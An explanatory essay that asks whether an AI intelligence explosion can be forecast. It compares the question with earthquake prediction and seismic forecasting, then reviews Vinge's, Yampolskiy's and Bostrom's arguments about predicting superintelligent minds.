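# Can the technological singularity be predicted? The earthquake comparison and the case for forecasting

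## The singularity, and the argument that it cannot be forecast

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change so fast or so deep that human affairs as we know them end. Most accounts centre on artificial intelligence (AI) and an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that years of progress happen within months or less. A singularity also requires change in the world beyond AI, so an intelligence explosion still confined to the software of a few laboratories would not yet count as one.

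The word "singularity" comes from a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague, Ulam recalled that this progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reprints the passage among the earliest examples of the idea. The passage is about technology in general and does not propose a mechanism or mention thinking machines.

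I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Telling the Future's 2026 account of the idea, *Is This the Singularity?*, includes his condition that the machine has to be docile enough to explain how people can keep it under control.

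Good's loop could start only once a machine beat people at everything, but in the version researchers discuss now, an AI system only has to be good at AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of such a process, describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems. A single organisation might run the equivalent of millions of first-rate human researchers, according to a paper by more than twenty scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which the Israeli news site Srugim reported under the headline *"Millions of digital researchers"*. The loop would then produce superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, whereas Good's loop started with it.

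Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's mechanism. He used the term in this sense in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni* and developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a 1993 NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge added the claim that human extrapolation fails once minds greater than human drive events. In a passage that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Vinge said that writers of hard science fiction had already run into "an opaque wall across the future".

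The image comes from physics. A gravitational singularity is a point where the equations that describe space and time stop making sense, which *Telling the Future* compares to dividing by zero. In a black hole, an event horizon surrounds this point, and no light from inside the horizon reaches an outside observer. Vinge's wall resembles the horizon more than the point at the centre. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the debate, explains that people before a singularity cannot foresee what follows it, just as nobody outside a black hole can see into it. So from early on the word described both a kind of change and how little anyone can know about it.

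### Three meanings, one of them circular

In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. They include accelerating growth, the arrival of superintelligence and, almost the opposite of the first, the inflexion point at which progress begins to slow. Few if any people defend a fourth meaning, that progress becomes literally infinite, but Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" leads people to assume a mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

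The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the main uses of the term in 1998, and Sandberg credits him with the grouping. Some people mean that technological development becomes extremely fast, some mean that superintelligence comes into existence, and others mean that there is a point in the future, also known as a prediction horizon, beyond which nobody can say anything useful in advance. A person can accept any one of these and doubt the rest, as Bostrom did in a comment on Vinge's work, where he wrote that he was "not at all sure" that unpredictability would hold.

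Bostrom had made a logical objection to the third meaning before that comment, in *Re: Black Goo* (1997), a message to an internet mailing list. He was answering a writer who had followed Vinge in defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that whether such a singularity has occurred depends on who is looking and when. If change sped up immensely, feedback cycles shortened and computing power exploded, but one observer found a way to make a single meaningful prediction about what comes next, then by this definition no singularity would have occurred for that observer, even though everything that made people want the word would be happening. Bostrom proposed to keep "singularity" for the upheaval itself, whether or not its outcome is predictable, and to call the limit on foresight "the horizon". He also hoped that the change of name would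 make the idea less useful as an excuse to stop thinking.

Under the third meaning, the singularity is the point beyond which nobody can predict anything, so "the singularity is unpredictable" is true by definition, just as "all bachelors are unmarried" is. The definition doesn't establish that such a point exists. Whether a period of very fast, AI-driven change would be unpredictable is a factual question that no definition can settle.

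Confusion starts when someone defends a claim about the singularity under one meaning of the word and then uses the claim under another. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* makes this easy because it defines the singularity as a combination of acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity that nobody can see past, which makes unpredictability part of the definition. The same mixture appeared in the news in the summer of 2026. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* introduces the singularity as the threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advancement. Musk's evidence that we might have passed the threshold was that AI systems had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. These capabilities bear on speed and superintelligence, but it takes a further argument to show that prediction has failed.

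### What "unpredictable" could be about

Even setting aside the circular meaning, "an intelligence explosion is unpredictable" is vague, because it could refer to any of four things: whether the transition happens, when it happens, what form it takes (the process that produces it and who runs that process), and what the world is like during and afterwards. Being able or unable to predict one of these does not automatically mean the same is true of the others.

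In the 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and would matter enormously, but he could not have said in what year a bomb would be ready to test, though that would have been valuable to know. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an entry on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses his case to distinguish predicting whether a technology will arrive from predicting when. It likewise expresses confidence that dangerous AI is coming but gives no date, and it adds that not knowing the date is different from knowing that it is far off.

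Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives a grimmer example, of an event whose immediate results are easier to predict than its timing or its political consequences. A terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Physics rules out predicting when the bomb will explode, but anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating. It is also safe to expect anguished public discussion afterwards, but much less safe to say what legislators will do.

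The form of a singularity is also a separate question from its timing. In 1965 Good described a feedback loop that is still central to the subject. In the same paper he judged it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the century, which did not happen. The loop gives only a rough idea of the form, however. As Sandberg points out, a singularity might be local, with one small group rising suddenly, or global, with broad change across the whole economy, and it might run at the speed of computers or at the pace of historical change.

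Vinge is best known for saying that nobody could see past the singularity, but this horizon mainly limits predictions about its results. He still estimated when it would happen, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

His date range also shows that there is more than one kind of claim about the future. A prediction, strictly speaking, is a statement that a specific event will happen at a stated time, in a stated place or form, and with a stated size, such as "A magnitude 7 earthquake will strike this city next Tuesday." A forecast is a probability that an event of a given class will happen within a given period, such as "There is a one in five chance of at least one such earthquake here in the next thirty years." A person can have good grounds for that forecast without knowing whether an earthquake will strike next Tuesday.

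The same holds for AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027 at not far below 50 percent. If 2027 passes without one, his estimate will not have been false, because a single case can refute a prediction but not a forecast. Forecasts fail as a group, when events that a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance happen much more or much less often than 30 percent of the time.

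People who call something unpredictable usually deny only the first of these abilities. Yampolskiy, who defends one of the strongest claims of unpredictability in the field, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are. He says this does not rule out statistical analysis that does better than chance, although he thinks it limits how good such analysis can get.

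### The argument

The comparison with earthquakes enters at this point. Strain builds up along a fault for decades or centuries. People who live nearby know that it will be released some day, and nobody can give them the day or the magnitude. To someone who sees AI progress in that light, capability builds up year after year and a break may well be coming, but a calendar for it is out of reach, and so is any plan that depends on one. Step by step, the argument runs:

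1. Transitions of this kind resemble earthquakes, whose time and size nobody can predict.
2. Nobody knows in advance what form an intelligence explosion would take.
3. A specific response needs knowledge of the time or of the form.
4. So nobody can plan a specific response.

A specific response here means one that fits a particular event, such as an evacuation on a given day or a rule for a given kind of system. The argument still allows general caution.

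The argument is logically valid. If a specific response requires at least one of two pieces of knowledge, and both are missing, then no such response is possible. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the three premises or show that a word changes meaning within the argument. "Knowledge" may be such a word. The earthquake premise is that no one can make a prediction, but the premise about planning does not specify whether a response needs a prediction or only a forecast.

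The premises also cover the four questions unevenly. The earthquake premise is about when an intelligence explosion would happen. It also mentions size, which bears on the results, since the size of an intelligence explosion would be how far AI capability rises before the process slows down. Premise 2 is about form. Premise 3 is about planning, which is not one of the four questions, and the argument uses it to get from ignorance to helplessness. A defender of the argument can still be quite sure that an intelligence explosion will happen, as a resident of a fault zone is sure that there will be another earthquake.

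People who study AI offer support for the first two premises that does not depend on the earthquake comparison. On timing, Mowshowitz observes that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when and how things happen. Past observations are noisy, so nobody can measure the acceleration exactly. Vinge went further and expected the event that sets off the singularity to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", as quoted by Live Science. If those researchers do not foresee it, a government ministry is unlikely to. On form, Vinge's essay lists several quite different routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including intimate links between people and computers and biological improvement of the human brain.

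The planning premise draws on ordinary experience. A city can evacuate before an earthquake only if somebody knows what day it will strike. A rule for enormous new data centres will not cover an intelligence explosion that comes from better software on existing machines.

The conclusion matters because people are already making plans of the kind it rules out. The scientists in Srugim's report want governments to draw up contingency plans for a range of scenarios and to limit how much advanced systems may improve within a set period. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names particular challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring, including new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI, and proposes steps to take now. If the argument is sound, work like this is either guesswork or too general to count as a specific response.

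Vinge did not draw that conclusion from his image of a wall. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", granted that it could be catastrophic, and asked, "What can we do to make the bad versions less likely?" The question only makes sense if present actions have some foreseeable effect on what lies beyond the wall.

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that if an explosion is possible it will happen, and that there is probably not much anyone can do about how it turns out. He thinks no country or company will stop altogether, and that once the process starts, AI safety research will immediately fall behind. On his illustrative figures, slowing progress by half might delay the explosion from 2032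 to 2037 but would change little else. Knowing the exact date would therefore not change Smith's conclusion, but it would undermine the earthquake argument, whose third premise allows that a known date might be enough to plan on.

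## What can and cannot be predicted about earthquakes, and how far the comparison holds

According to premise 1, an intelligence explosion resembles earthquakes, whose time and size nobody can predict. The premise is right about earthquakes. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors them, states that neither its scientists nor any others have ever predicted a major one, as sisma's *Why Earthquakes Resist Prediction, and What Seismology Offers Instead* (2026) reports. By a prediction, the agency means one that specifies the time, place and magnitude, and people who claim to have made one have usually left out at least one of the three. However, seismologists regularly publish earthquake probabilities, which engineers use to design buildings.

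### Why nobody can name the day

The plates that make up the earth's surface move past each other by a few centimetres a year. Where they meet, friction locks the fault between them, and the rock on either side slowly bends and stores energy. When the stress somewhere on the fault exceeds what friction can hold, a small patch slips and passes stress on to its neighbours. The rupture spreads if the neighbouring patches were already close to slipping, and otherwise it stops. A magnitude 8 earthquake can therefore begin in the same way as a magnitude 2 earthquake that nobody notices.

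To predict which it will be, a seismologist would have to know how close every patch was to slipping. Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, a short article in *Science*, that this is hopeless because the outcome depends on "a myriad of fine details" of physical conditions throughout a large volume of rock, most of it far out of reach of any instrument. Even if someone had the measurements, no theory existed that could turn them into a prediction.

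Their argument drew on self-organised criticality, an idea from physics usually illustrated by a pile of sand onto which someone drops one grain at a time. The pile steepens until it is close to collapse, and after that the next grain may move nothing, start a small slide or bring down a whole side. The big slides have no special cause. If the earth's crust is in such a state, any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one, and there need not be any distinctive preparation to detect. Geller and colleagues found support in the sizes of earthquakes worldwide, which follow one smooth curve from the tiniest shocks almost to the largest, as one would expect if large and small earthquakes have the same origin.

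*Science* printed two replies later that year, together with the group's response, under the title *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (1997). Max Wyss of the University of Alaska objected that the crust can't be on the verge of failure everywhere and at all times, because strain has to build up before an earthquake can release it. In Hawaii, rock had been compressing for decades before the 1975 Kalapana earthquake released the same amount of strain. Wyss also pointed out that 10 to 30 percent of large earthquakes follow foreshocks, which are smaller earthquakes that come days to months earlier. He argued that some process must be preparing the main rupture, and that instruments might one day detect it. Richard Aceves and Stephen Park of the University of California, Riverside, complained that seismologists had given up too early. Each test of a method has to wait for an earthquake, and they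 wrote that if seismologists had been more patient, an experiment at Hollister, California, might have recorded the damaging Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989.

Geller's group replied that seismologists can identify a foreshock only after the larger earthquake has happened, because nobody has found a way to tell it from an ordinary small earthquake. The group compared earthquakes to car accidents. Speeding often comes before an accident, but very few cases of speeding lead to a serious one. Statisticians can estimate how many accidents there will be, but not where and when each will happen. Even after a crash has begun, its severity depends on how drivers, cars and other objects interact.

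Wyss's point about strain has held up better than his hopes for foreshocks. Sykes, Shaw and Scholz (1999), in *Rethinking Earthquake Prediction*, argued that complexity does not rule out prediction on every scale of time and space. They accepted that the crust of a whole continent is in a critical state, but called this true "only in an uninteresting way". A large earthquake lowers the stress around its rupture zone, and the stress takes time to build up again. They therefore thought that on very active faults one could say something about when the next large earthquake is due, but hardly anything about the one after that.

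The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Geller and colleagues rejected predictions of a particular earthquake on a particular fault within a few years, but they endorsed statistical estimates for a general region over 30 to 100 years. They also had in mind predictions that could justify an evacuation, which must have few false alarms, few misses and narrow margins. Sykes and colleagues thought that less accurate statements could be useful too.

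### Parkfield and Haicheng

Parkfield, a Californian town on the San Andreas Fault, was the best place to test whether earthquakes recur at regular intervals. Significant earthquakes had struck there every 22 years on average, and the seismograms of 1922, 1934 and 1966 were almost identical, as the geophysicist Tkalčić recounts in *Parkfield, San Andreas, and the quest for a 'crystal ball'* (2026). The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes also had similar foreshocks, about 17 minutes before the main shock. Seismologists installed many instruments in the area and predicted with 90 to 95 percent confidence that the next earthquake would come between 1985 and 1993.

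The Parkfield earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. *Comparison with the forecast*, published by California's seismic network (CISN), found that it had fulfilled some elements of the 1985 forecast but not all. It occurred in the predicted place but more than ten years late. William Bakun, who had helped write that forecast, studied the recordings with Aagaard and other colleagues. Their 2005 paper, *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, reported no obvious precursors, even though the fault was one of the most closely watched in the world, and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

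Two members of Geller's group, David Jackson and Yan Kagan, doubted even the partial success. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (2006), they argue that the prediction was so vague that a chance earthquake could quite probably have fitted it. They also suspect that the apparent regularity came from selecting the data. The dates were a reason for caution, since the earthquakes of 1922 and 1934 were 12 years apart and the next came 32 years later. Missing a prediction made with 95 percent confidence is good evidence that the forecasters were too sure of their model. Similarly, researchers in Japan had said since 1976 that a great earthquake in the Tokai region was imminent. It had not come by 1997, while the Kobe earthquake of 1995 struck a fault for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction.

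People who believe in short-term prediction usually cite Haicheng, a city in north-eastern China. On 4 February 1975, the authorities evacuated much of the population, and that evening a magnitude 7.3 earthquake destroyed or badly damaged almost 90 percent of the buildings. An early account published by the USGS called the prediction "an extraordinary achievement" and estimated that the earthquake might otherwise have caused 100,000 casualties.

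Later evidence made the Haicheng prediction look more like luck. A swarm of small earthquakes, many strong enough for residents to feel, had begun more than a day earlier and may have led some people to leave their houses without being ordered to. The first reports listed very few deaths, but Geller and colleagues cite an official Chinese publication from 1988 that lists 1,328. They also note that belief in earthquake prediction was a test of political loyalty during the Cultural Revolution. The geophysicist Kelin Wang went to Haicheng in 2006 to learn how the prediction had worked, interviewed survivors and read newly declassified documents. He told TRT World, in *Why does earthquake prediction remain impossible?*, that the prediction was real but its success was "fortuitous".

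In July 1976, an unpredicted earthquake struck Tangshan, also in northern China, and killed at least 240,000 people. *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) pools the anomalies reported before both events, from well water levels to electrical currents in the ground, and finds that their number accelerated. But an official deciding whether to order an evacuation also needs to know how often such anomalies multiply when no earthquake follows, which data from two disasters cannot show.

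### The search for precursors today

A precursor is an observable change that reliably comes before an event and can be told apart from ordinary variation. Few candidates have met that standard. A group of prediction researchers invited nominations and set criteria for them, such as detection at more than one station and disclosure of negative results. They received 31 nominations. According to Geller and colleagues, none fully satisfied the criteria. Recent work with much better data shows that the standard is still hard to meet.

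Faults in the laboratory slip slowly, and then faster, before they break. Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, two geophysicists in France, looked for the same acceleration in nature. Individual earthquakes gave no clear signal, so they added up 3,026 GPS records from the two days before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. They checked whether the ground had begun to move in the direction that slip on the fault would push it. The sum rose slightly in the last two hours before the earthquakes. Critics pointed out that the rise disappears after subtracting the noise that all the stations in a region share. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed this, but found that the correction can also erase a real signal, as it did when they added an artificial one to the data. They estimated the chance that shared noise alone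 would cause such a rise at well below 1 percent, but concede that the signal is much weaker without the three earthquakes that contribute most to the sum.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, tried the same method on a single earthquake, the magnitude 7.8 rupture near Kahramanmaraş that killed more than 50,000 people in Türkiye and Syria in February 2023. Slip seemed to accelerate for several hours beforehand, but the acceleration vanished when they processed the satellite data from that day and the day before in one continuous run. They had first processed each day separately, which left a jump in the record at midnight, universal time, 77 minutes before the earthquake. The apparent signal had been strongest where the earthquake began, and none of 192 randomly chosen moments from the preceding weeks had produced anything like it.

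The record of small shocks before the Kahramanmaraş earthquake looks more promising. In *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization of earthquake catalogue features* (2026), Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues used a machine-learning program to sort clusters of small earthquakes by about a hundred features, such as how tightly they bunch together in space and time, without specifying in advance what a warning should look like. An unusual type of cluster appeared mainly in the last eight months before the Kahramanmaraş earthquake, the last three months before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, and the last two weeks before the 2014 Iquique earthquake in Chile.

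The team chose these three cases because earlier studies had found unusual activity before them, and then tried two harder ones. Before the 2016 Amatrice earthquake, which struck the same Italian mountain range as L'Aquila, no cluster of this type appeared. On Japan's Noto peninsula, the most alarming clusters were the aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, and only the least alarming type was left by the time the much larger earthquake of January 2024 struck. A method like this might help to raise or lower the estimated probability of an earthquake. But nobody could have used it to choose which day to leave, because the lead time ranged from two weeks to eight months and the method found no sign of two of the five earthquakes.

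Machine learning can predict earthquakes on laboratory faults about a metre in size, according to Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?* (2025). Researchers can break such a fault repeatedly and measure every stage. Natural faults offer far fewer examples because instruments have recorded earthquakes for only about 150 years, and a large one may return to the same fault only after several hundred or several thousand years, according to The New Indian Express' *Seismic challenge for AI*. The newspaper also reports that in a seven-month trial in China, an AI model from the University of Texas at Austin forecast nearly 70 percent of earthquakes up to a week ahead. Nobody has yet shown that it does as well in other regions or over longer periods.

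In October 2026 a Chinese-led team reported a still higher rate. It had marked 12 areas based on ring-shaped disturbances in seismic, magnetic and atmospheric data, and an earthquake followed within three months in 83 percent of them. UA.News' *Scientists report 83% match rate in China earthquake study* adds that the calculated and actual epicentres were on average about 280 kilometres apart. The significance of the match rate depends largely on how many earthquakes would have occurred by chance in such a long period and over such a wide area. One of the lead authors does not claim to predict earthquakes to the minute or within a few kilometres.

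### What seismologists can forecast

Forecasting works because small earthquakes are common and large ones are rare in a regular proportion. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described the proportion in the 1940s:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater in a region per year. The constant a reflects how active the region is, and b measures how quickly the number of earthquakes falls as magnitude rises. In most regions b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. An earthquake one unit larger also releases about 32 times as much energy.

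Suppose a region has one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more per year, and b is 1. Then log₁₀ 1 = 0 = a − 5, so a is 5. For magnitude 7, log₁₀ N = 5 − 7 = −2, so N is 0.01. The region should average one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more per century, even if nobody has recorded one there.

Converting a yearly rate into a probability requires one more assumption, that earthquakes occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process). The chance of no such earthquake in t years is then e^(−Nt), where N is the yearly rate. For 30 years it is e^(−0.3), or 74 percent, which leaves a 26 percent chance of at least one. This is a forecast in the strict sense, and it requires no knowledge of the stress on any fault.

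The result is sensitive to b. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Alim (2026) estimated a b of 1.42 for the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains in Central Asia. With that value and the same number of magnitude 5 earthquakes, a magnitude 7 earthquake would occur about once in 690 years, and the chance of one within 30 years would drop from 26 to 4 percent. The line also cannot extend to ever larger magnitudes, because faults have a limited length. In the worldwide data that Geller and colleagues show, the number of earthquakes falls off faster at the highest magnitudes.

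Official forecasts add what geologists know about individual faults. The best known is the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, or UCERF3, which the USGS and its partners released in 2015. It combines the rates of past earthquakes with how fast each fault moves and how long ago it last ruptured, and it allows for ruptures that jump from one fault to another. For the 30 years from 2014, it gives a 72 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco region, and a 7 percent chance of one of magnitude 8 or more somewhere in California. Sykes (1996), in *Intermediate- and long-term earthquake prediction*, already described 30-year probabilities for Californian faults as generally accepted and widely used. Such forecasts are hard to test because large earthquakes are rare. Jackson and Kagan complained in 2006 that the official models of the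 time had gained so many adjustable parameters that they were harder to prove wrong.

The assumption of independence fails badly after a large earthquake, which sets off many smaller ones. Seismologists can forecast these aftershocks over days. Their daily number falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the large earthquake, so there are about a tenth as many on the tenth day as on the first. In the standard model, ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), each earthquake can trigger others, much as one infection leads to more. Larger earthquakes trigger more, and the influence of each fades with time.

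Alim's results show that a forecast can get the average number of earthquakes about right and still badly underestimate the dangerous weeks if it underrates clustering. He divided his region into squares and counted earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in each square each week. In the test period, six of the 2,448 counts were three or more. A version of ETAS with Poisson counts predicted 0.72 such counts. Adding one parameter to allow for clustering raised the prediction to 4.45, and the finding held on new data from 2024 to September 2026.

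Alim also tested a neural network, but its advantage disappeared when he compared it with a simple model that had a separate baseline for each square. Stockman and Lawson (2024) likewise concluded in *EarthquakeNPP*, a set of standard tests for earthquake forecasting, that current neural models were not yet suitable for practical use, so these models have so far not replaced the older statistical methods.

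### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

An intelligence explosion differs from an earthquake in several features that decide how much anyone can know in advance.

| Feature | Earthquakes | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Many thousands, but few large ones on any one fault | None |
| Mechanism | Slip on a fault; the exact conditions of failure are unknown | A proposed feedback loop of unknown strength |
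| Measurable inputs | Strain near the surface, but not the stress at depth | Computing power, money, staff and test results, but not the threshold for runaway growth |
| Range of forms | One basic form | Several proposals |
| Human choices | Almost no influence | Influence at every stage |

The lack of past cases is the most serious difference for a forecaster. The 26 percent in the worked example came from counting magnitude 5 earthquakes, which works because they lie on the same line as those of magnitude 7. No known law connects the modest speed-ups that AI already brings to research with a runaway process. Drawing such a line would require assuming that the large case is the small case scaled up, which is what people disagree about. Faults also load at a nearly constant speed, so the last century is a fair guide to the next. But AI systems change from year to year, and the chance of an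 intelligence explosion presumably changes with them. In these respects, the earthquake comparison is too optimistic about forecasting AI.

The inputs to AI development are easier to measure than the forces that cause earthquakes. No instrument can measure the stress along a whole fault ten kilometres down, but people can count the chips, money and researchers that go into AI, and test the systems that come out. Companies keep some of this information secret, though a law could require them to disclose it. AI development also shows trends that forecasters can extrapolate, whereas a fault may show no visible trend before it ruptures.

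Even with good measurements of the strain building up on a fault, scientists can't predict the date of an earthquake. Satellites can track how the ground deforms around a locked fault, but nobody knows how much more strain the fault will bear. If there is a level of capability at which the feedback in AI development starts to sustain itself, AI forecasters have the same problem, because nobody has measured that level.

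Earthquakes and AI feedback loops are most alike in how they cascade. A rupture may die out after a few metres or run for hundreds of kilometres, and a feedback loop in AI research may die out or accelerate. How far a rupture runs depends on the condition of countless separate patches of rock. The AI loop might depend mainly on a few broad quantities, such as how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles. These quantities are uncertain, but researchers can estimate them with increasing accuracy. If small details also decide the loop's outcome, Geller's pessimism would apply to AI too, but that would have to be shown separately for AI.

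A planner in an earthquake zone knows that the ground will shake and roughly what shaking does to a building. Knowing this general form makes preparation possible, even though the details can be surprising. The Noto earthquake of 2024 occurred on a fault that nobody had recognised, and the Kahramanmaraş earthquake began on an unmapped branch and ruptured about 500 kilometres of fault. But people have proposed several very different forms for an intelligence explosion, and cannot check these against experience.

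Finally, a forecast can affect the timing of an explosion, but not of an earthquake, except for earthquakes that people cause, for example by pumping fluid underground. Companies and governments decide how fast AI develops, and a warning that an explosion is likely in two years could lead a government to slow development down or a company to race ahead. This makes the date harder to predict, but it also means that people can influence it. Geller's comparison with car accidents fits AI better in this respect, since road safety officials can't predict a single crash but can reduce the number of crashes by changing how people drive. However, AI policymakers have no accident statistics from which to learn what works.

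A defender of Premise 1 can still claim that nobody today can state when an intelligence explosion will happen or how far it will go, and can cite earthquakes as proof that people may understand a process in general without being able to predict the next instance. But earthquakes are unpredictable because of stress and friction in rock that nobody can reach, so the defender needs other reasons to show that AI will stay unpredictable. The comparison also doesn't support the stronger claim that even probabilities can't be estimated, since seismologists routinely calculate them for earthquakes. A probability for an intelligence explosion has to come from trends, models and judgement instead of a catalogue of past events, and it deserves less trust than the 72 percent for San Francisco.

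## Whether we can foresee minds and knowledge that do not exist yet

Two philosophical arguments imply that an intelligence explosion would be unpredictable even if it had nothing in common with an earthquake. Vinge argued that people cannot foresee what a smarter mind will do unless they are equally smart. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict a future discovery, since whoever predicted it would already have made it.

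### Predicting a smarter mind

A novelist can easily write a character who is much stronger than they are, but a much smarter one is hard to write because the novelist has to come up with the character's ideas. Vinge knew this problem from writing science fiction and applied it to history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines that did the same at much higher speeds would begin a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He could offer only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

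His argument has two premises. After a singularity, minds smarter than any human decide what happens, and nobody can predict the decisions of a mind smarter than their own. If both are true, no human can predict what happens after a singularity.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about prediction, and Yampolskiy offers a proof of it. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

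The proof only works against someone who claims to predict every decision. A chess beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, despite being a much weaker player. The proof also assumes that the only way to predict a decision is to work through the problem yourself. But a person might know what a system will do because it did the same in a hundred similar cases, or because a second copy of the system has already worked on the problem, just as someone who is bad at arithmetic can predict what a calculator will display by using another calculator.

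Yampolskiy, who does not rule out rougher predictions, suggests as a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. If that is right, foresight gets gradually worse as machines improve, rather than failing suddenly when they overtake people. Vinge later put his claim more mildly, writing in a mailing-list debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

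Yampolskiy also points to two general limits on predicting what computer programs do. Under Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will show a particular behaviour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds that we can find out what some programs do only by running them. Neither limit has much to do with intelligence, since some very simple programs are unpredictable in Wolfram's sense. Rice's theorem still allows us to predict the behaviour of many individual programs, as engineers do when they check aircraft software. Yampolskiy cites two physicists, Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable in broad outline even though their details can't be worked out without following every step.

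Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who warn that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, use chess to answer Vinge's argument. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they explain that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than they do, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They think that as a system gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

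A player can expect to lose to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose the player guesses each of Stockfish's moves by asking what a person of the player's own strength would do. If every guess were right, Stockfish would be no stronger than the player, and the game should be about even. The player expects to lose because some of the guesses will be wrong in ways that favour Stockfish. The belief about the result therefore contains information that the guesses about single moves lack.

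Yampolskiy accepts that we can predict a program's goal without being able to predict its actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew that it would try to win.

### When nobody knows the goal

We know what Stockfish's goal is because its programmers chose it and the rules of chess define a win. Saying that a superintelligence will reach its goal predicts something about the world only if we also specify the goal.

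Bostrom tried to predict the far future in a comment on Vinge's work, and Yampolskiy quotes the comment at length. Bostrom reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. The most influential people of the time would plausibly hold only a fairly small number of different values. For each value, some state of the world contains as much as possible of what is valued, and the world would probably settle into one of these states. On this view, the way to predict the far future is to find out what the builders of the first superintelligence will want.

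The weak point is the inference from the builders' values to the machine's. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would share its builders' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. But modern AI systems acquire their aims in training, and developers cannot reliably check what those aims are. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the builders could therefore be wrong about the machine.

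Some predictions hold for almost any goal. A system with large ambitions can use energy, materials and computing power, so it will probably try to get them. One discussion that Yampolskiy reviews includes the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. People who found it could infer that the cables were there to carry power efficiently, even if they had no idea what the power was for. Physics also excludes some possibilities. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thought it "ridiculous" to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, and suggested working out what the laws of physics would still forbid. Bostrom combined resources and physics in his boldest prediction, that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

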